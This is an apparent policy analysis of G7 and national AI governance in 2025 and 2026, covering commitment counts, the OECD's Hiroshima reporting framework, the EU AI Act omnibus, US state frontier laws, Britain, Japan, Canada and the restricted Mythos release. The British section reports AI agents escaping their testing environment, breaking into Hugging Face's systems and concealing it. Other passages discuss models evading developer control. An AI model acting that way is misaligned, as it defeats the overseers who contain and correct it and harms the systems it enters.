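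The word "safe" still appeared in a few places. The Kananaskis leaders had to use the old phrase once, because it is in the title of the labour plan they had promised at Apulia. The Cyber Expert Group wrote of "safe AI adoption". In a press release of May 2026, the OECD (2026) still described the Hiroshima framework as a way to promote "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", though its web announcement of the same launch has only "trustworthy AI". Japan also kept the full phrase, as 安全・安心で信頼できるAI, in the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*, which summarises a plan for the Friends Group, the countries that support the Hiroshima process. Of these examples, only the labour plan's title is in a text that G7 leaders or ministers agreed.

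### What the 47% figure measures

Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, writes that digital subjects made up 47% of all commitments at Kananaskis. The number comes from the G7 Research Group, whose analysts go through summit documents and count each promise. Kirton gives the parts:

- 47 commitments in the AI statement
- 21 in a statement on quantum technologies
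- 2 in the chair's summary, one on each subject

That makes 70 of the 148 commitments, or 47%. AI alone accounts for 48, or 32%. The AI statement contains 47 commitments.

Part of the jump in the digital share comes from the smaller total. According to Goheen and van Nieuwstadt (2026), in *G7 France*, the leaders made 68% fewer commitments at Kananaskis than the year before because they did without a long communiqué. Digital commitments more than doubled, from 33 to 70, but their share would have been only 15% if the total had stayed at Apulia's 465. Bitter also writes that the digital share had grown at every summit since 2009. In Kirton's table, however, it fell from 8.3% at Hiroshima to 7.1% at Apulia.

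The count does not measure how much each commitment matters. "We will power AI now and into the future" counts as one commitment, and so does the work plan on energy. Researchers in the group also sometimes disagree on the numbers. Kirton finds 25 AI commitments at Apulia, while Scott (2026), in *G7 France*, says AI made up over 85% of the 33 digital commitments, which would be 29.

Kirton classifies only 8 of the 47 commitments in the AI statement (17%) as recognising any risk, compared with 21 of 24 (88%) at Charlevoix in 2018, when Canada was also the host and Trump was also US president. Kirton concludes that Canada deliberately moved the emphasis from risks to rewards. The emphasis did move that way, but the two percentages exaggerate the change. At least seven of the Charlevoix commitments are about things like lifelong learning, the participation of women or the use of AI by small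 companies, so Kirton must have counted some of these as recognising risk. Kirton did not count a similar Kananaskis commitment on encouraging girls to study science.

### Did members keep their promises?

The G7 Research Group also checks whether governments act on a sample of their commitments. Each member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none, and the group converts the average *s* into a percentage:

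compliance = (*s* + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

By June 2026 six of the eight members, counting the EU, had fully complied with the promise to keep investing in AI programmes for small firms, while Japan and the United States had partly complied. The average is therefore 6 ÷ 8 = +0.75, or 88%. van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, also give these scores:

| Commitment from the AI statement | Average | Members that only partly complied |
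|---|---|---|
| Invest in AI adoption by small firms | 88% | Japan, United States |
| Use AI to build secure and affordable energy systems | 88% | Japan, United Kingdom |
| Help developing countries close digital divides | 94% | Germany |
| All 20 commitments assessed, on every subject | 80% | |

The AI scores are thus above the summit's average. The four AI commitments that the group assessed from earlier summits also scored comparatively high, averaging 92%, against 78% for all subjects since 1975. Kirton takes this to mean that governments "then do back home" what their leaders promise together.

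The compliance scores are weak evidence that G7 commitments changed what members did. The Hiroshima commitment that scored 100% was to hold discussions on generative AI by the end of the year, which was easy to do. Governments that want economic growth would probably have paid for AI programmes without a G7 statement, and the scores cannot separate what they did because of Kananaskis from what they would have done anyway. The three commitments from the AI statement that the group assessed were also about use and access. High compliance therefore shows that members continued policies they already liked. Nobody has used these scores to test whether members would keep a promise that cost one of their companies money.

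### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The reporting framework, through which organisations describe how they follow the Hiroshima code of conduct, was the part of the G7's work that still dealt directly with advanced models. G7 governments asked the OECD in 2024 to develop a way to monitor the code (UK government, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process*, 2024). They agreed on the questions at the end of that year, and the OECD opened the framework on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

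Taking part involves a few steps. An organisation first fills in a form on the OECD's website. Since May 2026, when version 2.0 replaced the original, it states whether it develops models, builds applications or deploys other companies' systems, and concentrates on the questions that fit its role. It then answers questions on seven themes, which the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* lists:

1. how it identifies and evaluates risks
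2. how it manages them and keeps its information secure
3. what it publishes about its systems
4. who is responsible inside the organisation, and how it deals with incidents
5. how it labels AI-generated content or records its origin
6. what research and investment it supports
7. what it does for wider human and global interests

Organisations answered the first version in free text, which made the reports hard to compare. Several questions in version 2.0 combine checkboxes with space for an explanation, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see what each means by it. The OECD publishes the reports on its AI policy website and analyses them together. Organisations can report at any time, and the OECD invites them to update their answers every year.

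Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, committed to take part when the OECD launched its framework for monitoring application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). By April 2025 there were 19 reports. *広島AIプロセス等の国際・国内動向報告* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, shows 25 by February 2026, when the Indian company Infosys was the newest participant. The first results under version 2.0, published on 2 October 2026, contained 31 reports.

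The OECD designed the new version to attract small firms and companies that only use AI, so the rise from 19 to 31 does not mean that twelve more frontier developers had joined. According to an OECD (2026) announcement, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report under it by late May, including a railway and bus operator in Paris and a preparatory school. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI were on the list, but Google and Anthropic were not, although both had committed to the first version. By the end of September, there were far fewer reports than pledges.

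The reports can still be useful. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a company database. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 20 of the 26 described specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight described assessing an agent together with the tools, data and other systems it can reach. This broader assessment matters because an agent that is harmless in a chat window might delete files once it has access to them. The finding also gives the other organisations something specific to copy.

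The OECD does not inspect the companies that submit reports. If a developer reports that it red-teams its models before release, readers may not learn how long the testers had, what they found, or whether managers delayed the launch as a result. Organisations with the worst practices can choose not to report, so the average report probably describes better practices than the average company follows. Biden's executive order, since revoked, had at least required frontier developers to give their red-team results to the government, though not to the public.

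Employees, journalists and customers can hold a company to its public statements, and in some countries regulators can punish firms for deceiving consumers. Commercial motives may also encourage openness. The American software company Salesforce described reporting as a "competitive advantage" in a post on the OECD's blog, *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. But the same motives give companies a reason to report their strengths and leave out their failures. Without outside checks, readers cannot easily tell whether a company that writes careful reports also develops AI carefully.

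### New Delhi and the network's new name

In February 2026 India hosted the next summit in the Bletchley series, the AI Impact Summit. The OECD and Japan presented the Hiroshima framework there on 17 February, but the main subjects were development, skills and access to AI. This time all seven G7 members and the EU supported the declaration, as did China, and nearly 90 countries and organisations endorsed it. They called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, again omitting the word "safe", and relied on voluntary initiatives.

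The United States could sign the New Delhi declaration and still reject international rules on AI, because the declaration gave no international organisation any power over American companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the US delegation, told the summit on 20 February that "we totally reject global governance of AI". A week earlier, the UN General Assembly had appointed a scientific panel on AI over American opposition.

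The Paris statement had not done so either, so the difference may be one of emphasis. The priorities in Paris included international governance and sustainability, whereas the Indian hosts put more weight on spreading the technology. The New Delhi declaration also did little to answer Britain's complaints in Paris about governance and national security, so Britain's signature makes its explanation for the earlier refusal less convincing.

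The International Network of AI Safety Institutes had also changed its name by then, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The old name no longer fitted well because the British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from theirs. The new one describes the network's methods but not their purpose. A government that fears loss of control and a government that wants to help its companies sell reliable products can both use better measurements without agreeing on which result should stop a release. In October 2026 the French chair's statement on frontier models listed the network, under its new name, among the bodies whose work the G7 could use, as 春夏冬 reported.

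## 2025 and 2026: how each member changed its own AI policy

As the G7's joint statements turned to AI adoption, the members' own policies mostly moved the same way. The EU postponed a large part of its AI Act, Britain kept delaying a law it had promised, Canada let its AI bill lapse, and Japan passed an act without fines. The clearest movement the other way came in the United States, where California, New York and Illinois put legal duties on frontier developers while the White House was trying to stop states from regulating AI.

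### The United States: Washington against the states

On 23 July 2025 the White House published the action plan that Trump had ordered in January. It has more than 90 federal measures on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security (The White House, *White House Unveils America’s AI Action Plan*, 2025). In the preamble, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Agencies had to find and repeal regulations that could hold up AI, including environmental ones (Washington Examiner, *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan*). The government would also promote exports of American AI, which made the other G7 members potential customers.

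The plan did address some dangers. It called for CAISI, the renamed American institute, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It also recommended research on how to understand and control models, since even their developers cannot fully explain how they work. But this work was for officials and researchers, and no rule required developers to act on it.

The plan also put financial pressure on the states. According to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, the budget office and other agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding. Linklaters' *White House’s AI Action Plan* describes the state laws as a patchwork that affects innovation and compliance. The complaint is fair because a start-up that sells nationwide may need legal advice on dozens of different laws. A federal statute could replace them, but Congress had not passed one, so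 blocking the state laws would have left frontier developers with hardly any binding safety rules.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump used an executive order to tell the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. A president cannot repeal state laws by order, and by December 2026 Congress had not overridden them either.

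SB 53 took effect in January 2026 in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order, and puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who warn of dangers. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The definition includes models that evade their developer's control, a risk that G7 leaders and ministers left out of their main AI texts in 2025.

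New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits would address the main weakness of the California law and the Hiroshima reporting framework, which is that both rely largely on companies' own accounts. The penalties are modest. California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation but cannot block a release. The federal government began introducing its own limits on frontier models only in April 2026.

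### The EU: Draghi's diagnosis and the code for large models

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on competitiveness that the European Commission had requested. He argued that Europe had largely missed the first digital revolution and might miss AI as well, since American companies had developed about 70% of foundation models since 2017. He estimated that the EU needed to invest an extra €750 to €800 billion a year. He blamed regulation, but also separate national markets, a lack of venture capital and expensive energy. A year later he called for pausing the AI Act's high-risk rules until Europe better understood their drawbacks.

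The Act's duties for general-purpose models started on time, on 2 August 2025. To help companies meet them, the Commission had published a code of practice three weeks earlier, which independent experts wrote after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all suppliers, and a chapter on safety and security for those whose models pose systemic risk. Under the safety chapter, a developer:

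1. writes a framework that says which levels of risk it will accept
2. tests each model for dangers that include weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control
3. sends the AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market
4. reports serious incidents, within two days in the most urgent cases

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, as did Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, which had lobbied against binding rules for their models in 2023. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act still applies to Meta, which has to show in some other way that it complies.

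The code is voluntary, but it is much stronger than the G7's code of conduct because the AI Act backs it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine suppliers of general-purpose models that break the Act and, as a last resort, order them to restrict or recall a model.

### What the digital omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act through an omnibus, a law that changes several others at once (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). Under the draft, the duties for high-risk AI systems would have started some months after the Commission decided that technical standards were ready, or at a final deadline if they were not ready by then. Parliament and the member governments preferred fixed dates. They reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with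 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied.

| Rule | Earlier date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, exams and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
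| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

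National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) says it would be a mistake to treat this as a broad pause in European regulation. The older bans and the extra duties for models above 10²⁵ operations remain, and the new ban on sexual images followed a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok.

The omnibus also changed what the AI Act requires. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures that support this, without guaranteeing any particular level of knowledge. Firms that decide their system is not high-risk after all must still register it, but with less information. The Commission can also exempt products from parts of the AI Act where older safety laws already protect people equally well.

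The EU chose a separate solution for machinery. For example, a factory robot might use AI to stop its arm when a worker comes too close. Its maker would have had to comply with both the EU's machinery law and the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Instead, the Commission must now write the AI requirements into the machinery law so that they apply by 2 August 2028. If the AI only makes the robot faster, it will usually not count as a safety component, unless a fault could endanger somebody. The EU says in the regulation that the level of protection will stay the same, but nobody can check this until the Commission has written the requirements.

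Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also lists a wider enforcement role for the AI Office among the main changes. The office now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from another firm in the same group. It would supervise an assistant that OpenAI builds on an OpenAI model, for example, while national authorities would still supervise a start-up's hiring tool built on the same model. This part of the omnibus strengthens supervision of the largest developers if the office gets enough staff. Lawmakers apparently doubted that it would, since they asked the Commission to give it "a sufficient number of permanent personnel".

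### Sovereignty and the meeting in Dublin

The main AI element of the Commission's technology sovereignty package of June 2026 was a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. When the Commission announced plans for this law in April 2025, it aimed to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The package and the omnibus were both meant to make Europe more competitive, the omnibus by reducing companies' obligations and the package by providing computing power that companies lack in Europe.

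EU leaders held their first dedicated discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026), Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, attended to discuss Europe's position, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has long warned about advanced AI, joined the talks on safety, cybersecurity and jobs. Before the meeting, António Costa, the president of the European Council, named the priorities as competitiveness, "AI sovereignty" and international cooperation on governance, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026).

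Von der Leyen told the leaders that the EU was planning seven gigafactories worth about €30 billion, and that technological sovereignty as a whole would need at least €500 billion, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Seven was three more than the EU had planned in February 2025, but the project had stalled by the time of the Dublin meeting, according to Stanciuc's *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (2026). On safety, Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation and promised to return to AI in February 2027. The leaders announced no new duties for developers.

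### Germany, France and Italy

Germany wanted the high-risk rules to come later and to exempt more of its industry. At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025, the German and French governments called for a 12-month delay. The next day, the Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months. Chancellor Friedrich Merz also wanted to take industrial AI out of the Act. He largely got his way on machinery, which German companies export in large quantities, but medical devices remain under the Act. Germany also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the law, which added to the problem that the EU gave as a reason for the delay.

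France supported the delay, but President Macron has put more emphasis on building a European AI industry. After the Dublin meeting he called for more investment and faster decisions, and said that European AI companies should find computing power, capital and customers in Europe. He and Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, invited technology leaders to Paris on 2 December to discuss this. France resisted the AI Act's binding duties for frontier models in 2023, but defended the Act in its G7 press kit of May 2026. This defence is consistent with supporting the delay, which covers hiring tools and medical devices and leaves in place the duties of frontier developers, most of which are American.

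Italy became the first EU country with a comprehensive national AI law, which entered into force on 10 October 2025. The law cannot replace the AI Act and explicitly adds no duties beyond the Act's for AI systems or general-purpose models. It deals mainly with people who use AI or are harmed by it. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI, lawyers and other professionals must tell clients when they use it, and judges must make their own decisions. Anyone who spreads a harmful deepfake of a person without that person's consent can go to prison for one to five years. The law also authorises up to €1 billion of investment in companies working on AI, cybersecurity and related technology. Italy tightened some rules within months of Germany and France asking for a delay, but the two policies hardly conflict, since a ban on malicious deepfakes does not burden robot makers.

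### Britain's missing bill

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By October 2026 the government had not introduced such a law, according to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given the government a power to make rules on AI, mainly against illegal AI-generated content, but the government had not used it.

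The government moved faster on growth. In January 2025 it accepted a plan with 50 recommendations, including "AI growth zones" where data centres would get planning permission more quickly, and a twentyfold increase in public computing power by 2030. In May 2026 the King's Speech, which lists the laws a government intends to pass, again contained no AI bill (IAPP, 2026). It did include a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would create "sandboxes" where companies can test products, including AI, in controlled conditions (DLA Piper, 2026).

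According to Privacy Laws & Business' *New regulatory sandbox powers*, the British government argued that sandboxes make a country more competitive, and pointed out that financial firms in an earlier scheme had launched faster and raised more capital. Selection may explain some of this, because a regulator is likely to admit firms that already look promising. Policy Connect, a British think tank, called sandboxes and growth zones useful but "not a substitute" for legislation. Sandboxes have little bearing on frontier models, because companies in other countries train and release those models without a British sandbox.

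Pressure for a law increased after several incidents in the summer of 2026. In one, AI agents from OpenAI escaped from their testing environment, broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems and tried to hide what they had done. Andy Burnham, who had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. Narayan's statements on legislation varied from week to week. In a letter of 23 September, he kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). At the Labour conference shortly afterwards, he refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". On 12 October, in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

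At the conference Narayan also claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres and its copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer that trains on unlicensed works may have to pay damages, but the training is usually not a crime. British copyright law also does little about the risk from models trained abroad and sold in Britain.

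The UK's nearest thing to a frontier AI law was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens rules for essential services such as hospitals and energy. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said the government was considering how to use the bill against "AI cyber and loss of control risks", for example through reports of near misses. A week later the government proposed an amendment to help it find out how AI cyber incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause as a very broad power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. The House of Commons considered changes from the House of Lords on 24 November (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*,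 2026), but the bill was still not law at the end of the month.

Members of Parliament wanted the government to do more. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to demand access to models, require incident reports or stop a release. The AI Security Institute had kept its early access to new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Narayan's statement shows that this took weeks of talks with the companies and the US government. The committee also made an economic case for trust, estimating that wider use of AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the economy.

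On 30 November Burnham called for international agreement that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He also announced a cabinet committee on AI and pointed to another £500 million in the budget, to be shared between testing frontier models, cyber defence and protecting public services. Six days later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a British law that would require independent tests. He told the BBC that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*, 2026). He also argued that one country's law could achieve little when American and Chinese companies build most frontier models (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

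Burnham and Reynolds can both be right if the checks come through an international agreement. But the fear that Britain would lose access to AI models is probably exaggerated. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept selling their models in the EU after its rules on large models took effect, and they have not left California. Britain is a smaller market than the EU or the United States, so a company might find it easier to do without British customers, but a law that only required the tests these companies already allow would give them little reason to leave.

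### Japan's law without fines

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The law mainly promotes AI. It created an AI headquarters made up of the prime minister and all other ministers, and it requires the government to write a national plan for AI research and use. Companies have to cooperate with official measures. If AI violates people's rights, the government can investigate and give the company guidance or advice, but it cannot fine the company under this act.

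The government left out penalties because existing laws already apply whether or not the offender uses AI, and because Japan was far behind in adoption. A 2024 government white paper found that 9% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States. In the first national plan, which the cabinet approved in December 2025, the government aimed to raise the share of users to 50% and later 80%.

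This approach is easier to defend for ordinary uses of AI than for frontier models. A Japanese bank that ignored official advice would risk its reputation and its relationship with its regulator. An American developer with few staff in Japan has less to lose, and if its model helped someone attack a power grid, the existing laws would mostly apply after the damage. Japan has tried to fill this gap through the Hiroshima process and its own safety institute, but both depend on companies' cooperation. The act at least gave the government a legal basis for asking questions, which it lacked when it relied on guidelines alone.

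### Canada: from adoption first to "AI for All"

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended parliament. His successor, Mark Carney, appointed Evan Solomon as the country's first AI minister in May. In June, shortly before the Kananaskis summit, Solomon said that Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation. He named four priorities: the growth of Canadian AI companies, adoption, trust and sovereignty. He did not plan to reintroduce the old bill unchanged.

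Solomon had promised a national strategy by the end of 2025 but missed the deadline. Narcity's *National artificial intelligence strategy to be released next week, Carney says* describes how the debate changed in the meantime. Critics complained that the government's advisers leaned too far towards industry, the public became more worried about safety and social effects, and Canada moved closer to other middle powers that were friendlier to regulation.

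Canada published its strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. It includes more than C$2 billion of spending, some of which the government had already announced (Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*, 2026). The measures include a public supercomputer, help for small firms and a programme to teach people about AI (Digital Watch's *Canada launches AI for All national strategy to accelerate adoption*). The government also wanted to restrict surveillance pricing, where a shop uses data about customers to charge them different prices (Q107's *Canada unveils AI strategy with plans for widespread adoption, data centres*).

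Solomon wrote in the foreword to the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that Canadians want "safe, reliable, and sovereign AI". A year earlier, the word "safe" hardly appeared in the leaders' statement from the G7 summit that Canada hosted. At the strategy's launch, Carney linked prosperity to countries' ability to "build, adopt, and govern AI on their own terms" (Prime Minister of Canada's *Transcript*). Canada had plans and money for building and adopting frontier models but no law to govern them, and a strategy cannot oblige a developer to do anything.

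### What delay saves and what it costs

The best argument for the EU's delay is practical. The EU says in the omnibus that the technical standards were late and that many countries had not set up their authorities. A firm that sells a hiring tool must show that the tool is accurate and robust, but without standards it has to guess how a regulator will measure this. It might pay for tests and then have to repeat them, which a large company can afford but which may lead a start-up to drop the product.

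There is also evidence that digital rules can reduce innovation. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) found that the EU's data protection law caused about a third of the apps in Google's app store to exit, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of those apps may have been worthless or intrusive, but the paper also estimated a loss to consumers. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked in a letter for a two-year pause of the AI Act. The letter shows that the companies expected high costs, but it is not independent evidence of what those costs would be.

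It is much harder to show that delay makes Europe competitive. The high-risk duties had never applied, so they could have caused the gap Draghi described only by making investors nervous. The Commission estimated that its whole digital simplification package, of which the AI changes were only a part, would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Even if the full saving came in a single year, it would be less than 1% of the extra investment Draghi wanted every year, which was at least €750 billion. For a European company that wants to train a frontier model, the stalled gigafactories are probably a greater handicap than rules about hiring software.

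The 16-month delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules leaves people who apply for jobs, loans or benefits with less protection, though not without any. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused more than 20,000 parents of benefit fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm that selected people for checks, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. Data protection law already applied, but the regulator fined the tax authority only after families had gone into debt. The high-risk rules are meant to catch such faults before anyone uses the system.

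The delay will last much longer for some systems because of an exemption for existing products. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the new deadline, it can generally keep selling the same type without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Public authorities have a separate deadline, but a private employer could use an exempt hiring tool for years. Companies therefore have some incentive to release products before December 2027 and change them as little as possible afterwards. A shorter delay, or an end date for the exemption, would have dealt with the missing standards while leaving the public without these protections for less time.

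### Which differences in law narrowed

By December 2026, G7 members' rules for everyday AI were more alike than two years earlier, mainly because the EU had postponed its own. An employer in Munich that bought a hiring tool had to follow data protection and anti-discrimination law, much like one in London, but the AI Act's high-risk duties would not apply until December 2027. Every government also had programmes to promote AI adoption and wanted more domestic computing power.

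Rules on frontier developers in the US and the EU have also become more similar, in this case because American states added duties. California and the EU now both require large developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and a developer can use much of the same work for both.

| Member | Main instrument in December 2026 | Specific legal duties on frontier developers | Enforcement |
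|---|---|---|---|
| EU, including France, Germany and Italy | AI Act, as amended | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, prevent theft | AI Office, with fines and a power to restrict models |
| United States | Federal plan and orders; state laws | None in a federal statute; published frameworks and incident reports in California, with New York and Illinois to follow in 2027 | State authorities, with fines |
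| United Kingdom | Existing regulators and voluntary tests | None | AI Security Institute tests models but cannot demand access |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | None beyond the general duty to cooperate | Government can investigate and advise |
| Canada | "AI for All" strategy | None | None |

The largest remaining difference is what a government can do when a company disagrees about a risk. If a developer insists that its new model is safe, the Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation and in the end restrict the model's sale in 27 countries. California can fine a developer that breaks its own published framework. Britain probably has the most experienced testers of any G7 government, but if they found a serious danger, they would have to persuade the company to act.

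## April to August 2026: US limits on frontier models and the Evian summit

Until 2026 the G7 members argued about how to regulate frontier models and mostly assumed they could buy them. On 12 June 2026, three days before the G7 leaders met at Evian in France, the US government barred foreigners from the two newest models of the American company Anthropic. The other members then had to consider that the United States could cut off their banks, hospitals and ministries from the best AI.

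### Mythos and its restricted release

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Because intruders could use it to break into systems such as an electricity company's, Anthropic did not release it to the public. It gave the model to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools.

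G7 governments took the model seriously. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) describes all the leaders as "shocked" by it. That is hard to verify, but in June they asked their cyber experts to respond to "recent developments regarding frontier artificial intelligence models".

Anthropic shared Mythos with organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water, communications and health services, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. In mid-June the EU was still seeking access to study the model's implications. As a side effect, Anthropic's precaution left organisations outside the programme unable to use the model to defend themselves.

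Anthropic was already in conflict with Trump's government. The Defense Department had designated it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to take the company's products out of military work. Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and cyber defence (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order*).

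### What the ministers agreed in Paris

The G7 digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May, less than two months after the Mythos announcement. Their declaration (G7, 2026) did not name the model, but it put "malicious cyber activities" first in its list of misuses, ahead of chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The ministers gave no reason for leaving out nuclear weapons, which the Hiroshima code of 2023 had included.

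In Paris, the ministers proposed "a pro-innovation approach to addressing these risks". They also wanted governments to understand advanced AI, and they wanted to use technology to build resilience. Governments at Bletchley in 2023 had also called for "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, but their text warned of catastrophic harm and the Paris text did not.

If a government learned that a new model could break into hospital networks, it could cite the Paris declaration as a reason to study the model and strengthen the hospitals' defences, but it would have no G7 commitment to cite when asking the developer to wait.

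The declaration omits loss of control, although every G7 member had accepted it as a risk at Seoul in 2024. The ministers' only example of a danger that needs no attacker is a "design flaw", which might include a model that evades its operators. That reading is generous, since the term would also cover minor errors, such as a chatbot giving wrong train times.

The ministers said little about how governments would get to examine the most advanced models. They discussed access mainly as a matter of openness, and endorsed common terms for describing how open a model is. They hoped this would help ensure "access to a greater diversity of models". This might help a small firm looking for a model to adapt, but it would not help a government test a closed model such as Mythos.

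### The dispute about energy

The ministers' best-documented argument with the United States was about the environment. The wording of the passage on data centres shows how American reservations weakened it. The ministers recognise that AI will put growing pressure on electricity grids "at current energy production levels", which presents the problem as a shortage that more power stations could solve rather than a reason to limit consumption. They only "note" France's overview of good practice, leave the sharing of knowledge about efficiency voluntary, and do not mention climate change or emissions.

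France may have kept a reference to sustainability in the ministers' call for energy that is "secure, reliable, durable, and affordable". The French word *durable* also means sustainable, and Agence Europe's article, translated from French, uses "sustainable" there. An English reader would more likely think of equipment that lasts.

Dawn reported that Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, admitted it was "highly ambitious" to hope for firm and detailed measures from Washington. France could still act alone, and Le Hénanff cited energy taxation as one tool it could use. The American objections that Dawn and Agence Europe describe concerned the costs of building AI, not the dangers of using it, and neither outlet mentions a similar dispute over loss of control.

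### The executive order of 2 June

Four days after the Paris meeting, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly called him to object.

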